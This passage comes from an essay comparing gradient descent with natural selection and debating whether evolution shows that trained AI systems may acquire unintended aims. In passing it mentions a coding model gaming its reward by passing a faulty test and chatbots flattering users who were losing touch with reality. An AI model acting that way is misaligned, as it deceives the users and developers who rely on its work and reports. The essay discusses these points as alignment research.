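which points in exactly the direction that gradient descent would take. When a mutation is tiny, only the part of it that runs up or down the slope affects whether it survives. The sideways parts are as likely to go one way as the other, so they cancel out over many runs. The steps here have the same average length on steep and gentle slopes. If the rule sometimes accepts a harmful mutation too, and does so less often the more harmful it is, the average becomes ordinary gradient descent.

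Random mutation and selection can produce the same wrong rule as gradient descent. The first tidying robot, trained by gradient descent, learned to clear the floor because location stood out more than rubbish in its camera image. It picked up rubbish from a shelf 2.5 per cent of the time. Suppose we instead start its two weights at zero, mutate them with a standard deviation of 0.01, and keep any change that doesn't raise the loss. After about 360 attempts, the robot is right 99 per cent of the time in training. If we repeat this with many robots, about two thirds of them will pick up rubbish from a shelf between 1.9 and 3.2 per cent of the time.

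Whitelam and colleagues tested the result on networks that learned to reproduce a sine wave. In a network with 7,489 weights, each weight's average over 100 runs of mutation was almost identical to its value under gradient descent, though individual runs scattered around this average. The mutations also had to be extremely small. For a network with 90 weights, each run took ten million attempted mutations to get as far as gradient descent did in a million steps, and gradient descent worked equally well with steps ten times as large.

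Gradient descent's speed advantage over selection widens as networks grow. Mutating $N$ weights moves the network a distance of about $\sigma\sqrt N$, but nearly all of that movement is perpendicular to the gradient, and selection moves the network only about $0.4\sigma$ downhill per attempt. A gradient step of the same length goes $\sqrt{2\pi N}$ times as far downhill, which is about 217 times as far with 7,489 weights and about 79,000 times with a billion.

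The equivalence doesn't cover large mutations, which can still improve a network but by a different path. It also doesn't cover populations that mix parts of different members, as sexual reproduction mixes genes. But it shows that computing the slope doesn't by itself change where selection leads. Someone who expects networks to end up with better aims than evolution gave animals needs another reason, such as who chooses the criterion or what the process acts on.

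### A criterion that people choose

Developers choose the training text, tasks and rewards, and can revise them when they dislike the result. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient* therefore compares training to dog breeding. Over about ten thousand years alongside humans, dogs have developed lower levels of stress hormones than wolves and a strong hormonal response to human faces. Many modern breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked.

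Even so, the essay concedes that superintelligent dogs might replace us with owners who loved and played with them more. Breeders could see that their dogs were friendly, but no dog ever had the chance to design a better owner, so breeders could not select for dogs that would refuse to do it. Winter's problem of untested responses therefore remains even when people choose the selection criterion.

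A chosen criterion can also contain mistakes. A coding model can raise its reward by passing a faulty test, even if its code is wrong. An animal can't raise its fitness this way, because fitness depends on the descendants it leaves and not on a measurement of them. Developers can fix the test, which nobody could do for evolution, but they first have to notice the fault.

### Genes build brains that learn

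Natural selection changes genes, and genes affect behaviour mostly by building a brain that then learns for itself. Gradient descent changes the network directly. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares stress this difference in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive. The 405 billion weights of Llama 3.1, the language model they use as an example, take up about a thousand times as much space at two bytes each.

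Evolution and learning within a lifetime also run at very different speeds. Pope assumes, conservatively, that a brain makes two updates a second, which comes to about 1.2 billion in a generation of 20 years. Selection then adjusts the balance of genes once, and death erases everything the brain learned except what the person taught to others.

Midler and Pan Vazquez (2025), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, simulated evolution and learning together. Each network's starting weights served as its genes. Each network learned by gradient descent for a while, and the ones that did best after learning had offspring. The offspring inherited the parent's starting weights with small random changes, but nothing the parent had learned.

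After 2,000 generations of this, a newborn network could balance a pole for about 5 time steps, no better than an untrained network's 7. Ordinary gradient descent and ordinary selection on performance both reached the maximum of 1,000. In a second task, networks had to link items such as a canary with attributes such as wings. Newborn networks again did badly, but after 4,000 generations they needed only 148 passes through the data to learn the task, compared with 1,597 without evolution.

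Selection had produced good learners, but nobody could have told this from their performance at birth. The speed test used the task their ancestors had practised, so it doesn't show that they would learn anything else quickly. The method also took a lot of computation. With about 100 networks per generation and 100 passes each, evolving the networks took some 40 million passes and saved their descendants about 1,450, so developers have little reason to train large models this way.

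### Is human evolution evidence about AI?

Yudkowsky and Soares think that training will produce AIs with aims their developers didn't intend. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, a supplement to their book, gives the example of squirrels, which had to survive winters long before any brain could plan for winter. Selection gave them an urge to hoard nuts instead. Humans likewise inherited a taste for sugar, and they kept it after learning why it had been useful.

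Some writers expect gradient descent, like evolution, to reinforce whatever improves the score soonest. For example, users rewarded chatbots for flattery, and some chatbots went on flattering people who were losing touch with reality. An AI might pick up many such drives while it is still fairly simple, then pursue them in new ways once it is capable enough to have new options.

Pope's best argument against this is that people today learn in the modern world. They weren't trained on the ancestral savannah and then released into a world of ice cream and contraception, as people often describe it. A child learns to love ice cream by eating and enjoying it, while her brain is still learning. Ancestral and modern humans are like two networks trained in different environments, so a difference in their behaviour doesn't show how one trained network will act in a new environment.

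In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (artificial general intelligence), Steven Byrnes (2021) instead compares evolution to the engineers, the genome to the program they write, learning within a lifetime to training, and an adult to the trained network. On this view, the human counterpart of a network's reward is the brain's own reward signal, not the number of descendants.

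This comparison is less alarming, because people mostly come to want the kinds of things they have found rewarding. But they don't maximize reward, since most would refuse a drug that brought lasting bliss at the cost of their family. Both comparisons suggest that the aim can differ from the criterion, but this one suggests that the difference is likely to be smaller.

Learning within a lifetime is also an imperfect analogy for training. Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, observes that networks have separate phases of training and use, and that developers train them on an entire internet of text. People keep learning as they go. These differences don't refute Pope's point that gradient descent, like learning in a brain, changes the circuits that produce behaviour.

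Yudkowsky and Soares accept that point and argue that it makes matters worse. Our ancestors benefited from looking friendly, and with so few genes available, the simplest way for selection to produce that appearance was to make people who really were friendly. Gradient descent can produce a huge number of separate patterns for sounding friendly, so real friendliness is less necessary. The essay on dog breeding draws the opposite conclusion. No dog's genome contains the idea of a good companion, but a language model can explain what people want from one, and training can connect that idea to its behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a model can predict what drunk people will say without getting drunk.

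Comparing sizes can't settle this dispute. The experiments on Claude partly support both sides: training on near-copies of a test improved behaviour mainly on that test, but the improvement from training on good advice carried over to different situations.

Pope also rejects the inference from evolution that AI abilities will suddenly leap ahead as human abilities did. Pope argues that humans leapt ahead when culture let each generation keep some of what the last had learned. Even if culture passed on only one part in 10,000 of that learning, knowledge would have accumulated about 100,000 times faster than through genes. AI training does not discard learning on a comparable scale, so it has no similar gain to make by starting to keep it. Pope concludes that nobody should cite evolution at all when forecasting the speed of AI progress, but still thinks AI could advance fast for other reasons,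 such as AIs doing AI research.

*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that this standard would rule out most arguments from past cases. But the standard excludes only cases whose cause we understand and know to be missing from AI, and it seems reasonable to set those aside. If Pope explains the human leap correctly, the leap is one of those cases and tells us very little about AI.

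We don't need an analogy to show that selecting for something doesn't guarantee a product that wants it. The tidying robot example shows this with two weights. Byrnes made much the same point in a 2023 answer to CuriousApe11's question *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, saying that evolution is a perfectly good example of this fact about learning algorithms, but that others would do.

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* (2026) accepts only this weak claim. It compares arguing from evolution today to estimating a current war's casualties from the average of past wars when reports from the current war are available. It adds that no genome of reasonable size could make every person grow up wanting descendants above all else, whatever their surroundings. Evolution's failure to do this is weak evidence about a process that can adjust the finished brain.

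Tests of trained networks are better evidence about current networks than squirrels are. They are weaker evidence about AIs much more capable than their developers, which worry Yudkowsky and Soares most. Humans became much more capable after selection had shaped their desires, so they remain a relevant example for that question, but they are only one example, and the process that shaped them acted on genes.
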